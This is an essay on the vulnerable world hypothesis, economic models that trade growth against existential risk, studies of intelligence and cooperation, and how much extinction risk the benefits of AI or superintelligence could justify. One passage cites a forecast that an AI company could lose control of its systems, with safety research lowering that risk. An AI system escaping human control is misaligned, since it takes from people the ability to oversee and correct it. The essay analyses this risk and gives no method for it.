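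A reader in a forum discussion, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, objects that the urn metaphor makes disaster sound inevitable, since anyone who keeps drawing must eventually find the black ball if there is one, though the reader adds that Bostrom does not say this. The objection to the metaphor is fair, because one invention can make a later one less dangerous. For example, a fast way of making vaccines would reduce the danger of a new virus. Bostrom allows for this when he says that a vulnerability can close once protection becomes affordable.

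### Recipes for ruin

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calls simple, easily executed and immensely destructive methods that nobody could control "recipes for ruin", and shows how close the atomic bomb came to being one. A one-kiloton explosion releases about as much energy as $50,000 of electricity, so the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima released less than a million dollars' worth. The Manhattan Project was expensive because the fissile material was hard to make. Nielsen also quotes Ted Taylor, a US bomb designer, who said that someone who already had plutonium could make a crude bomb so simply that he did not want to describe how.

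Nielsen argues that such recipes could exist even though nobody has stumbled on one, because people do not usually find weapons by accident. There are so many ways to arrange matter that billions of years of chance have tried almost none of them, but someone who understands the subject can go straight to the dangerous ones. This is the strongest reason to think that intelligence itself adds to the danger. It is also why Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, could call the atomic bomb "the biggest fool thing we have ever done" and predict that it would never go off.

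Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and sand made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire. But burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so a hot enough spark and a little oxygen could start a fire that spreads across the whole planet. The inhabitants would be safe until they had learned a good deal of chemistry, after which any one of them could start such a fire.

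He does not think humans know of any recipe this bad, and he takes seriously the opposite possibility, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis. He also points out that whether something is a recipe for ruin depends on more than physics, since a virus is much less dangerous to people already immune to it. So clever people can remove some recipes as well as discover them, if they develop the defence in time.

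In an interview with Sina, *Michael Nielsen on being a wise optimist about science and technology* (2025), Nielsen says it is amazing how far countries have agreed not to use certain weapons. Armies avoid biological weapons partly because a disease can infect their own side. Chemical weapons are easier to aim, so he finds the restraint over them harder to explain. He wonders whether humans have inherited something like the tendency of many animals to threaten each other without fighting to the death. If instinct is part of the explanation, restraint did not depend on people being clever, and they might keep it or lose it as they became cleverer.

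### A race between two numbers

Economists have tried to describe the race between dangerous and protective technology with equations. A simple version, close in form to the one with which Aschenbrenner, in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, began, is

hazard = k × Aᵉ × S⁻ᵇ

Here A is destructive power, S is the strength of the safeguards, and k sets the scale. The exponents e and b measure how strongly the hazard responds to A and S. If both exponents are one, doubling A doubles the hazard and doubling S halves it.

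If more intelligent people raise destructive power by half and safeguards by a fifth, the hazard becomes 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25 times what it was. If they raise safeguards by half and destructive power by a fifth, it becomes 0.8 times what it was. Raising both by half leaves the hazard unchanged. But if e is two and b is still one, the hazard grows with the square of destructive power. Raising destructive power and safeguards by half then makes the hazard 1.5 times what it was, and safeguards would have to become 2.25 times as strong to keep it unchanged.

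We cannot derive the exponents from the history of the bomb. If A is the number of warheads and e is one, the fall from 70,000 warheads to 12,000 would have cut the hazard by more than 80 percent. Hardly anyone believes that the cuts reduced the chance of nuclear war that much. Petrov's false alarm would have been almost as dangerous if each side had had a fifth as many missiles.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use a different equation, in which people pay for safety by giving up some of what they could consume:

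hazard = k × Aᵅ × xᵝ

A is now the level of technology, which also sets how much people could consume, and x is the share of that amount they do consume. The assumption is that β is larger than α. With α = 1 and β = 2, if technology doubles and people spend the whole gain on safety, x falls to a half. People then consume as much as before, and the hazard becomes 2 × ¼, half of what it was.

Whether people would do this depends on how rich they are. In the model, a planner weighs consumption against survival. While people are poor, an extra dollar is worth a lot to them and the planner spends nothing on safety, so the hazard rises with technology. As they grow richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the planner gives up more and more consumption for safety and the hazard falls. This rise and fall is called a Kuznets curve, after an economist who thought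 that inequality rises and then falls as countries get richer. People have a chance of surviving indefinitely only if doubling their consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar by more than half.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example starts in 1949, when two rival powers first had the bomb. In the example, the hazard today is about 0.1 percent a year and begins to fall around the middle of this century, and humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65 percent. A ten-year jump in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The example is not a forecast, since they chose some of the numbers to make the curve easy to see.

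Faster progress helps in this model because people spend less time at each dangerous level of technology. Catastrophe is certain at any speed unless the hazard eventually falls towards zero, and if it does, getting there sooner is better. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The hazard might be lower for a while, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this were repeated enough times, one of the standoffs would probably end badly. On this view, a more intelligent population that had the bomb six years sooner would have been no worse off if everything else had also come six years sooner.

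The atomic bomb fits that proviso badly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safeguards improve on their own timetable and only the dangerous technology speeds up, which reduces the chance of surviving indefinitely from a positive number to zero. The treaties also came largely on their own timetable, because they depended on crises, elections and the deaths of Soviet leaders, and having more physicists would not have brought Gorbachev to power any sooner.

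The model also assumes a planner who acts for everyone. Such a planner would never have built 70,000 warheads to threaten the people it was planning for. Governments built them because they feared each other, and becoming richer does not remove that fear and may just pay for more missiles. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could reduce or reverse their result. They also cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that spending on existential safety is far too low, even for people who care little about the distant future.

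A forum post called *Summary* reports another doubt, from the philosopher David Thorstad. The first version of Aschenbrenner's model made the hazard depend on how much people consume, but Thorstad thinks the worst risks come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model answers this because its hazard rises directly with technology. But that model also assumes that every advance in technology makes people richer, and so eventually willing to pay for safety, whereas the hydrogen bomb made nobody richer.

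Other economists have reached more cautious results. In a model by Charles Jones, which *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares with Aschenbrenner's, growth competes with safety for the same inventors, though it is not bad in itself. In Aschenbrenner's model, larger economies face more risk each year, but getting through the dangerous period faster may still be worthwhile. Aschenbrenner warned from the start that if the hazard rises steeply with the size of the economy and research becomes much harder over time, catastrophe may eventually be unavoidable.

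Speed may not help if the main danger is a step risk, which comes from each new discovery, like each draw from Bostrom's urn. If each draw carries the same risk however quickly people draw, speed makes no difference, and stopping is safest. If running several risky experiments at once is more dangerous than running them in turn, going faster adds risk, unless the greater danger prompts people to take more care. A later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), argues that the growth rate with the least risk is usually above zero and may well be high. This claim is more careful because it allows that people could go too fast.

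How much a given amount of research improves safety is the most important unknown in all these models. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, makes the same point about AI. He starts from a forecast that an AI company going at full speed would have a 75 percent chance of losing control of its systems. If the company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops its systems at the original pace, reaching every stage the same number of months late, the risk in his scenario can fall to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years' service. But this works only if safety research is productive enough. Nobody has measured how much a month of such research reduces the risk from AI, as Gan notes, and nobody measured it for the bomb.

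### What seventy-seven years without a nuclear war can prove

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and two hostile powers have had them since 1949. That record alone doesn't prove that the safeguards work. Assuming the risk is the same every year, the table gives the chance of getting through 77 years without a nuclear war and the chance of a war in the next hundred years.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one | Chance of one in the next 100 years |
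|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 2% | 21% | 87% |
| 3% | 10% | 95% |
| 5% | 2% | 99% |

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is good evidence against a yearly risk of 5 percent. It is very weak evidence against a yearly risk of 1 percent, which would still make a nuclear war more likely than not over the next century. The same history is therefore consistent with both the view that intelligence produced adequate safeguards and the view that people were lucky. The risk has also varied over time. It was surely higher in October 1962 than in 1995, and it may be rising again now.

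Another problem is that only survivors can study the record. If a nuclear war would have killed everyone, anyone looking back will find that none has happened, however dangerous the period was. This matters less for nuclear war than it may seem, because most such wars would leave many survivors. Suppose the yearly risk was 2 percent and a war would have left half as many people to look back. Then about 35 percent of all the people who might be looking back would find a record without nuclear war, compared with 21 percent if a war left just as many people. The clean record is therefore somewhat weaker evidence of safety, and it would be no evidence at all for a weapon that left nobody alive.

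Close calls are more useful, because people survive to count them. Arkhipov's and Petrov's decisions were secret for years, and there are probably others known only to a few ministries. But even a full list would be hard to interpret. If officers caught ten false alarms, that might mean they were good at catching them, or that they were likely to miss the eleventh.

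## Whether more intelligent people are less dangerous

Petrov prevented a possible disaster by thinking clearly, so we might hope that a more intelligent population would contain more people like him. Steven Pinker thinks that a society that gets smarter may become more cooperative. Intelligent people see further ahead, and they often see that they would lose more than they gained by fighting. The opposing view is that intelligence serves whatever purposes a person already has. In *Is intelligence at the root of cooperation?*, Collins quotes and disputes the stronger claim that intelligence probably helps cheats more than cooperators, because cheating takes trickery.

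The hopeful evidence comes mostly from games that people played for small sums, and the worrying evidence mostly from people who committed murder, so the two are hard to compare.

### Playing for small stakes

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

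The economist Garett Jones, in a piece on Evonomics, compares cooperation to a potluck dinner, where the selfish plan is to bring a bag of chips and eat everyone else's casseroles. This works at a single dinner among strangers. If the same people meet every month, they will notice and may soon stop bringing casseroles. Repetition can therefore make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish people, if they think about next month.

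*Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) compared 36 experiments with repeated games, run at various universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often for every 100 points by which their school's average was higher on the SAT, an American admissions test. But schools with high scores also tend to have richer students, who may have other reasons to trust each other. Studies that tested the players themselves give mixed results. In 1974 Kenneth Terhune found a correlation of only 0.1 between a pair's average score and how often both cooperated, which could easily have been chance. In 1999 Nancy Segal and Scott Hershberger had twins play each other for a hundred rounds and found a correlation of 0.31.

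Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, gave students at the University of Warwick a test of visual puzzles, then invited the higher and lower scorers back to separate sessions without telling them why. The students played a repeated game in pairs. If both players cooperated in a round, each got 48 units. If both defected, each got 25. If only one defected, that player got 50 and the other got 12. After each round, the pair had a 75 percent chance of playing another. When a game ended, everyone changed partners and started again. Across all versions of the experiment, 792 people took part before the study appeared in a journal in 2019.

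Both groups cooperated about equally often at first. By the end, the higher scorers were cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time and the lower scorers about 40 percent. Much of the gap came from lower scorers who defected right after both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 units but lost them their partner's trust. Proto and colleagues think these players had a sensible plan but failed to stick to it. The two groups did equally well in a different game, in which breaking an agreement brought no immediate gain.

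The researchers also asked the students why they had cooperated. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they agreed that cooperating was the right thing to do or that it made them feel nice. So the higher scorers do not seem to have been kinder, but they were better at getting what both groups wanted. This fits both the hopeful view that intelligence helps people cooperate and the sceptical view that it does not change their motives.

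In another version, the chance of a further round was only 50 percent, and the higher scorers mostly cooperated as little as the lower scorers. The payoffs help to explain why. Suppose a partner will either cooperate until someone defects or defect from the start. The table shows the expected earnings from a whole game, and how likely the partner must be to cooperate for cooperation to be worth trying.

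| Chance of another round | Cooperating with a cooperator | Defecting against a cooperator | Chance of a cooperator needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 192 | 125 | 16% |
| 50% | 96 | 75 | 38% |
| 0% | 48 | 50 | never worth it |

When players expect few further rounds, they need much more confidence in a stranger to cooperate. In the last row the game happens only once, and a purely selfish player who understands the rules will defect. Kanazawa and Fontaine reported in *Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2013) that more intelligent players tend to defect. They think that human brains evolved for life among people who would meet again, and that intelligent players are quicker to grasp that an anonymous laboratory game is different. Their evolutionary explanation is speculative, but the behaviour is what a sceptic would expect.

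Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, found a more encouraging result in another game that people played only once. The players were 1,066 trainee truck drivers at an American company, who are more like the general population than students are. The first player could keep $5 or send it to an anonymous partner, who could then send back up to $5. The experimenters doubled whatever either player sent. A selfish partner would send back nothing. Drivers with higher IQs were more likely to send the $5. As partners, they returned more to a first player who had sent the $5 and less to one who had kept it.

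All of these effects were small, and the largest was that smarter drivers gave less to partners who had sent them nothing. The correlation with IQ was 0.07 for sending the money, 0.09 for repaying kindness and −0.17 for giving money to someone who had sent none. IQ therefore accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in each of the first two behaviors and about 3 percent of the variation in the third.

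Retaliation is useful in a repeated game because it teaches the other player not to cheat, but it can be a bad response to a mistake. In *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) had 214 people in Heidelberg play in groups that were either sorted by intelligence or mixed. The mixed groups cooperated more overall, and the lower scorers seem to have learned from the others. But higher scorers were less willing to forgive a defection in mixed groups than when they played among themselves. The researchers' explanation is that harsh strategies work better against partners who make more errors. A harsh response in the laboratory costs someone a few cents, whereas a harsh response to the false alarm from Petrov's satellites could have killed millions of people.

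Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that players cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma when they were told about each other's intelligence. The more intelligent players trusted their partners less when those partners were less able. If only some people enhanced their children and everybody knew which ones, the two groups might also cooperate less with each other.

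### Ordinary crime

Convicted criminals score about 8 to 10 points lower on IQ tests than other people, on average. Some of this gap may exist because clever criminals are harder to catch. Low scores are also associated with poverty, bad schools and violent homes, any of which might lead to crime by itself.

Comparing brothers removes many of these differences. In 2012 Thomas Frisell and colleagues matched the conscription test scores of about 700,000 Swedish men with their convictions for violent crime. Men with lower scores had more convictions, and allowing for their families' income and status hardly changed this. But between full brothers the relationship was about half as strong (a coefficient of −0.10 instead of −0.19), so roughly half of it seems to come from what brothers share, such as their parents and home. The other half could be an effect of intelligence, or of something that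 differs between brothers and affects both scores and behaviour, such as a head injury.

Extra schooling also reduces crime. Sweden lengthened compulsory schooling in the middle of the twentieth century, some districts years before others, so Randi Hjalmarsson, Helena Holmlund and Matthew Lindquist could compare boys who differed mainly in how long they had to stay in school. In 2015 they reported that an additional year cut a man's chance of being convicted by about 7 percent and of going to prison by about 15 percent. This is better evidence of cause than comparing graduates with dropouts. But besides raising IQ by a few points, a year of school leads to better jobs and keeps teenage boys busy during the day.

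The Perry Preschool experiment in Michigan, though small, suggests that education may reduce crime for reasons other than raising IQ. In the 1960s researchers randomly chose 58 of 123 poor children to attend a good preschool. Their IQs rose at first, but the advantage had gone by about the age of ten. Yet by the age of 40, only 36 percent of those who attended had been arrested five or more times, compared with 55 percent of the others. The preschool must have given them something else that lasted, perhaps self-control or better relationships with adults.

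Even if intelligence reduces ordinary violence, much of which is impulsive, it may not prevent planned attacks. More foresight might well stop a man from hitting someone outside a bar, but a person who spends two years growing a virus has already thought about it a great deal.

### Being clever about the wrong things

If people use intelligence to defend what they already believe, as they may, smarter citizens might quarrel more about weapons and be harder to persuade. In 2013 Dan Kahan and colleagues reported an experiment in which 1,111 American adults read a small table of invented results. For some, the table was about a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse, and of those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. So 75 percent got better with the cream and 84 percent without it, though the raw counts make the cream look effective. People who were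 good with numbers were more likely to see that patients did better without it.

Other people saw the same numbers presented as results from cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. Numerate people were about 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer if it favoured their political side than if it hurt it. Among less numerate people, the gap was about 25 points. Kahan concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively, checking the sums when they dislike the answer that first seems right.

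Later studies have mostly failed to confirm that numerate people are more biased. In 2017 Kahan and Ellen Peters reported that they had replicated their own result. But Emil Persson and colleagues registered their methods in advance for a 2021 replication and did not find the effect. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample of Americans. People who are good with numbers are probably about as partisan as everyone else. That is less alarming than Kahan's result, but it gives no reason to expect smarter voters to agree about nuclear weapons.

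### Intelligent murderers

Before the Nuremberg trial, the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave IQ tests to 21 leading Nazis. Their average was 128, and only Julius Streicher, who published an antisemitic newspaper, scored below 110. Hermann Göring scored 138. Hjalmar Schacht, a banker whom the court acquitted, had the highest score, 143. The scores show that intelligence does not prevent people from taking part in mass murder. Whether it makes them more likely to is unclear, because nobody tested a comparable group, and the leaders of most large countries would probably also score well above average.

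Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, recruited chemists, physicists, doctors and at least one trained virologist. In 1993 its members tried to spread anthrax, but used a harmless strain that vets use as a vaccine. In 1995 they released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. The sarin was impure, and they released it by poking plastic bags with umbrellas. Aum's scientists were intelligent enough to make a chemical weapon, but not a very good one. It is hard to imagine that higher IQs would have made the sect safer, unless they had also led its members to see through their guru.

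Both cases are anecdotes, which can disprove the claim that intelligent people never do such things but can't show how often they do. Studies of terrorists are somewhat better because they compare terrorists with the people around them. Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková studied 129 fighters from the Lebanese militant group Hezbollah who died in the 1980s and early 1990s. About 47 percent had at least attended secondary school, compared with 38 percent of Lebanese people of similar age. Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog studied members of violent Islamist groups from many countries. Of the 178 whose university subject they could identify, 78 were engineers, far more than one would expect from the number of engineering students.

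Education is not the same as intelligence. Terrorist groups may also prefer educated recruits. If many people volunteer for an attack, a sensible commander picks the ones who can read a map and keep a secret. The typical terrorist could then be well educated even if education made people less likely to volunteer. Whether the attackers' education reflects who volunteers or who is chosen hardly matters to the victims, because capable people carry out the attack in either case.

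### Deterrence as an intelligence test

In a 2009 exchange on an internet forum, one participant argued that nuclear deterrence was an IQ test that everyone with the bomb had passed. If each side can destroy the other, starting a nuclear war is suicide, and only someone both crazy and stupid would do it. By this reasoning, smarter people should be even less likely to start one.

The participant cited the Cuban missile crisis in support. On the day Arkhipov was arguing with his captain, a Soviet unit in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow. American leaders had agreed beforehand to attack if this happened. According to Robert McNamara, then the defence secretary, they changed their minds because it might have been an accident. He later learned that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had foreseen how Washington would read such an attack and had ordered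 his forces not to fire on the planes. Each side was trying to guess what the other would think, and intelligence helps with this sort of reasoning. Another participant replied that wanting to think through consequences probably mattered more than IQ.

If deterrence depends on leaders' intelligence, it must not require much. Stalin, Mao and Kim Jong Un all refrained from starting a nuclear war, as did several elected leaders who were not considered brilliant. Since all nuclear-armed leaders have been deterred so far, their restraint cannot show that more intelligent leaders would do better. It may not even show that they all understood the logic of deterrence, since some may have held back out of fear or horror, without much calculation.

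The most important reply in the exchange was that the United States had used the bomb on Japan when no other country could retaliate with one. Whoever first develops a new weapon will be in the same position. The original participant answered that the bombing of Japan had not threatened humanity's survival, and that nuclear weapons became an existential threat only when several countries had them. That is true of nuclear weapons, but a different weapon need not be in several hands to threaten humanity. As another participant pointed out, somebody who built an Earth-destroying bomb in a basement would threaten everyone without any rival to deter them.

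In the experiments, intelligence helped people cooperate when they expected to meet again, but did little when they expected few further rounds. Deterrence resembles the repeated game, while the first use of a new weapon resembles a game played once. A leader who expects to lose power and die within a week has almost no future to protect, and more intelligence might only help them see that.

Nuclear war also differs from the laboratory game in that there may be no second round. Proto's two groups behaved alike in the first round, and nearly all of the difference between them developed as students defected, suffered for it and learned to do better with the next partner. This is discouraging if the first mistake in a nuclear conflict is decisive.

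Someone in the forum exchange jokingly proposed a trial in which researchers would give nuclear weapons to a random sample of despots and enhance the intelligence of half of them, while scientists on the moon recorded the results. No ethics committee would approve it, but there is no other way to measure directly whether greater intelligence makes people less dangerous.

### A few leaders and a few killers

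Most of this evidence is about averages, but the worst dangers depend on a few people. Lone killers and national leaders matter most, and they raise different problems.

Suppose the hopeful view is right about killers, and raising someone's intelligence makes them less likely to want a massacre. If everyone gained 30 IQ points, people who moved from 115 to 145 would be about as peaceful as people at 145 are today. But nearly 120 times as many people would be above 145, so there would be roughly 120 times as many who were able to carry out a massacre and wanted to. If the hopeful view is wrong, and the newcomers keep whatever motives they had at 115, the number could be higher still.

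The result is different for harm that takes no special ability. Nearly anyone can already start a fire or drive into a crowd, so if intelligence makes people more peaceful, raising it would mean fewer attacks. Crime statistics mostly count harm of this kind, so they can support raising intelligence as a way to reduce assaults but provide almost no evidence about engineered viruses.

In some countries with nuclear weapons, one person can order a launch. If greater intelligence made each of these leaders a little more careful, the risk of a launch would fall, because raising everyone's intelligence would not create more national leaders. The hopeful view is therefore more plausible for leaders than for killers, and for existing weapons than for ones not yet invented.

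But we can infer very little about one leader from an average. Among the truck drivers, the correlation between IQ and repaying kindness was 0.09. With a correlation of that size, the more intelligent of two people picked at random would be the kinder one about 53 times in 100. Leaders are also unusual, because ambition and, in some countries, ruthlessness help people get to the top. A population could become much more intelligent and still end up with a reckless president.

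It may be easier to make a dangerous decision depend on more than one person than to make people more intelligent. If each of two officers has a 1 in 100 chance of mistaking a false alarm for an attack, and they judge independently, both will be wrong in an average of 1 in 10,000 false alarms. None of the experiments on intelligence found an effect nearly that large. In practice the officers would often be looking at the same faulty screen, so the improvement would be smaller.

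## How much risk the benefits of intelligence could justify

Two officers who judge independently can make a false alarm less dangerous, but nobody has found a safeguard that removes all the danger of new inventions. Anyone who wants more intelligence therefore has to accept some chance of catastrophe. Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how large a chance the benefits could justify. They mostly write about AI, whose benefits and dangers could both be enormous, but the same calculation would apply to a generation of enhanced people who might cure cancer or invent something worse than the bomb.

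The simplest version is a single gamble. With probability p everyone dies, and otherwise life gets better and stays better. If only people now alive count, the gamble is worth taking when

(1 − p) × new welfare > present welfare

So p has to be below 1 minus the ratio of present to new welfare. If success would make everyone's life twice as good, they should accept any risk of death below 50%. Most people would recoil from that, perhaps because they doubt that anything could make their lives twice as good, and ten times as much money almost certainly would not.

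### What a year of life is worth

Economists estimate the value of a life in money from what people accept for taking small risks. If a thousand workers each want an extra $10,000 a year to do a job that kills one in a thousand of them each year, together they receive $10 million for one expected death. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses about that figure for an American aged 40 with 40 years left, or $250,000 for each of those years. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption. We can therefore set present welfare at 6 and death at zero.

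Suppose that success multiplies consumption by ten. How much this adds to welfare depends on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer, which economists call curvature. With a curvature of 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of another dollar to them. With a curvature of 2, it cuts that value to a quarter, and with 3, to an eighth. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's, welfare is 6 + ln c with a curvature of 1, 7 − 1/c with 2, and 6.5 − 1/(2c²) with 3.

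| Curvature | Welfare now | Welfare with ten times the consumption | Highest acceptable p | Highest acceptable p for unlimited wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8.30 | 28% | 100% |
| 2 | 6 | 6.90 | 13% | 14% |
| 3 | 6 | 6.495 | 8% | 8% |

The last column shows that the acceptable risk depends heavily on curvature. With a curvature of 2, welfare cannot exceed 7, so unlimited wealth justifies hardly more risk than a tenfold increase. With a curvature of 1, welfare has no upper limit, and people should accept any risk short of certain death for unlimited wealth. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing, and economists usually assume a curvature above 1.

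The estimate that a year of life is worth six years' consumption is also open to doubt, because it comes from choices about tiny risks. If a roofer accepts $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, we still don't know how much he would want for a 1 in 4 chance, and he might refuse any amount. If a year of life were worth twelve years' consumption instead, the limit would fall from 28 to 16 percent with a curvature of 1, and from 13 to 7 percent with a curvature of 2.

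### How long to keep going

Jones first imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in each year that people use it. Another year of growth is worth 10 percent of consumption. The risk costs 1 percent of a life that is worth six times consumption, or 6 percent. So people should keep using the AI as long as

value of a year of life < growth rate / yearly risk

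Here the right-hand side is 10. As people get richer, they value a year of life at more and more years' consumption, and they should stop when that value reaches 10. With a curvature of 1 this takes 40 years, by which time consumption would be 55 times as high and there would have been a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. With a curvature of 2 people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk of extinction.

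If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the right-hand side is 5, and people should not use the AI at all, whatever the curvature. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up". In his example, that one-point increase reduces the time people should use the AI from forty years to none, and nobody can measure the yearly danger of an AI that precisely.

Poorer people should be more willing to accept the risk. With a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years' consumption and would want the AI even at the higher risk. Someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 years' consumption and would refuse the AI even at the lower risk. Any decision that applies to everyone would go against what one of them wants.

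### Why longer lives justify more risk than greater wealth

In a second model, Jones treats the danger as a single gamble at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite at once, and the death rate either stays the same or falls by half. The table gives the highest acceptable chance of extinction for each combination.

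| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a curvature of 2 or 3, the risk limits for wealth alone are lower than in the simple gamble, partly because people would get richer anyway. If consumption grows 2 percent a year without AI, it rises tenfold in about 115 years, so much of the gamble's benefit is getting the same wealth sooner.

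Halving the death rate makes a much larger difference. Jones discounts future welfare by 1 percent a year, and a person also has a 1 percent chance of dying each year, so the value of the future shrinks by 2 percent a year. Added up over all years, the future is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of life. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. People should then accept up to a 25 percent chance of extinction even without becoming richer, since three quarters of 67 is about 50. The extra wealth adds only 1.5 percentage points when curvature is 3.

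A rich person gains little from another dollar, but in this model another year of life is worth as much as the one before, except that it is discounted for coming later. Better medicine is therefore the most persuasive reason to take a large risk. If more intelligence mainly made goods cheaper, almost no risk of extinction would be worth taking unless the utility function's curvature were close to 1.

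### Surgery or roulette

Bostrom (2026) takes the medical argument much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He thinks humanity is like a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because a roulette player can put down the gun and go on living, whereas everyone now alive is going to die, and about 170,000 people do so each day.

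His first calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Healthy people of that age in rich countries have about a 0.07 percent chance of dying each year. At that rate, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. The gamble raises life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever p is below 97 percent. If success gave people only 20 more years, the limit would be 33 percent.

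The 97 percent figure depends on valuing a year of life in the thirtieth century as much as next year. Bostrom's later models often discount the future by 3 percent a year. At that rate, 40 years of life expectancy count as about 18 and 1,400 count as about 33, so the limit falls to 44 percent. The limit is 76 percent for someone with ten years left and 34 percent for someone with sixty. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than those who are young and comfortable.

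He also allows for extra years becoming less valuable as life gets longer. As he says, few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. But the curvature he takes from health economics, 0.26, accounts for little of this reluctance. It implies that people should accept up to a 40 percent chance of immediate death to double their remaining life, which most would surely also refuse. It lowers the limit in the first calculation only from 97 to 93 percent.

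A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom supposes that safety research reduces the risk by a constant proportion each year. Without discounting, the best time to wait is

(1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, and r is the rate at which research reduces it (0.105 for a fall of 10 percent a year). Bostrom sets the yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes at 1 in 40 before superintelligence (m₀), to match 40 years of remaining life, and at 1 in 1,400 afterwards (m₁). If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch immediately. The formula gives these waiting times:

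| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 2% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9 years | 4 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 20 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

When research is slow, waiting achieves too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime. When research is very fast, the risk soon becomes small, so there is no need to wait long. The longest waits come when the risk is high and research is fairly slow.

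Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then test that system and even get help from it. He therefore suggests developing AI quickly until that point, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This assumes that someone can stop at the right moment. A company only a few months ahead of its rivals could not pause for two years by itself, and Bostrom warns that a badly run pause might push the work into secret or military programmes. He does not present his results as policy advice.

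In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk could also stand for the expected share of people who die. On that reading, his first calculation would favour killing 97 percent of people for certain if the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years, since average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. Bostrom has replied to critics that he meant only to show when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. That is a reasonable defence of the calculation, but it means we can't use the 97 percent figure to decide whether anyone should take the gamble.

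### Whose lives count

Bostrom considers only people alive now. He planned to cover future generations too, but in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he says that this work "might never get done". The omission is striking because much of his earlier work was about the enormous number of people who might live later. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom argues in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom should take responsibility for choosing to publish this half of the question first. He also points out that people now alive care about future generations, so even an analysis limited to their preferences should include those generations.

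Including them changes the answer a great deal, because waiting is much less dangerous for humanity than for any one person. In Bostrom's formula, each person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, and even the actual worldwide death rate is about 0.8 percent. Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* imply about a 7 percent chance that something other than AI will cause an existential catastrophe over a century, or less than 0.1 percent a year. Suppose superintelligence would remove nearly all of this danger. If launching it today carries a 20 percent risk and research reduces that risk by 10 percent a year, people who care only about their own lives should wait 8 months, as the table shows. Someone who wants humanity to last as long as possible should wait about 31 years, until the risk is down to 0.7 percent.

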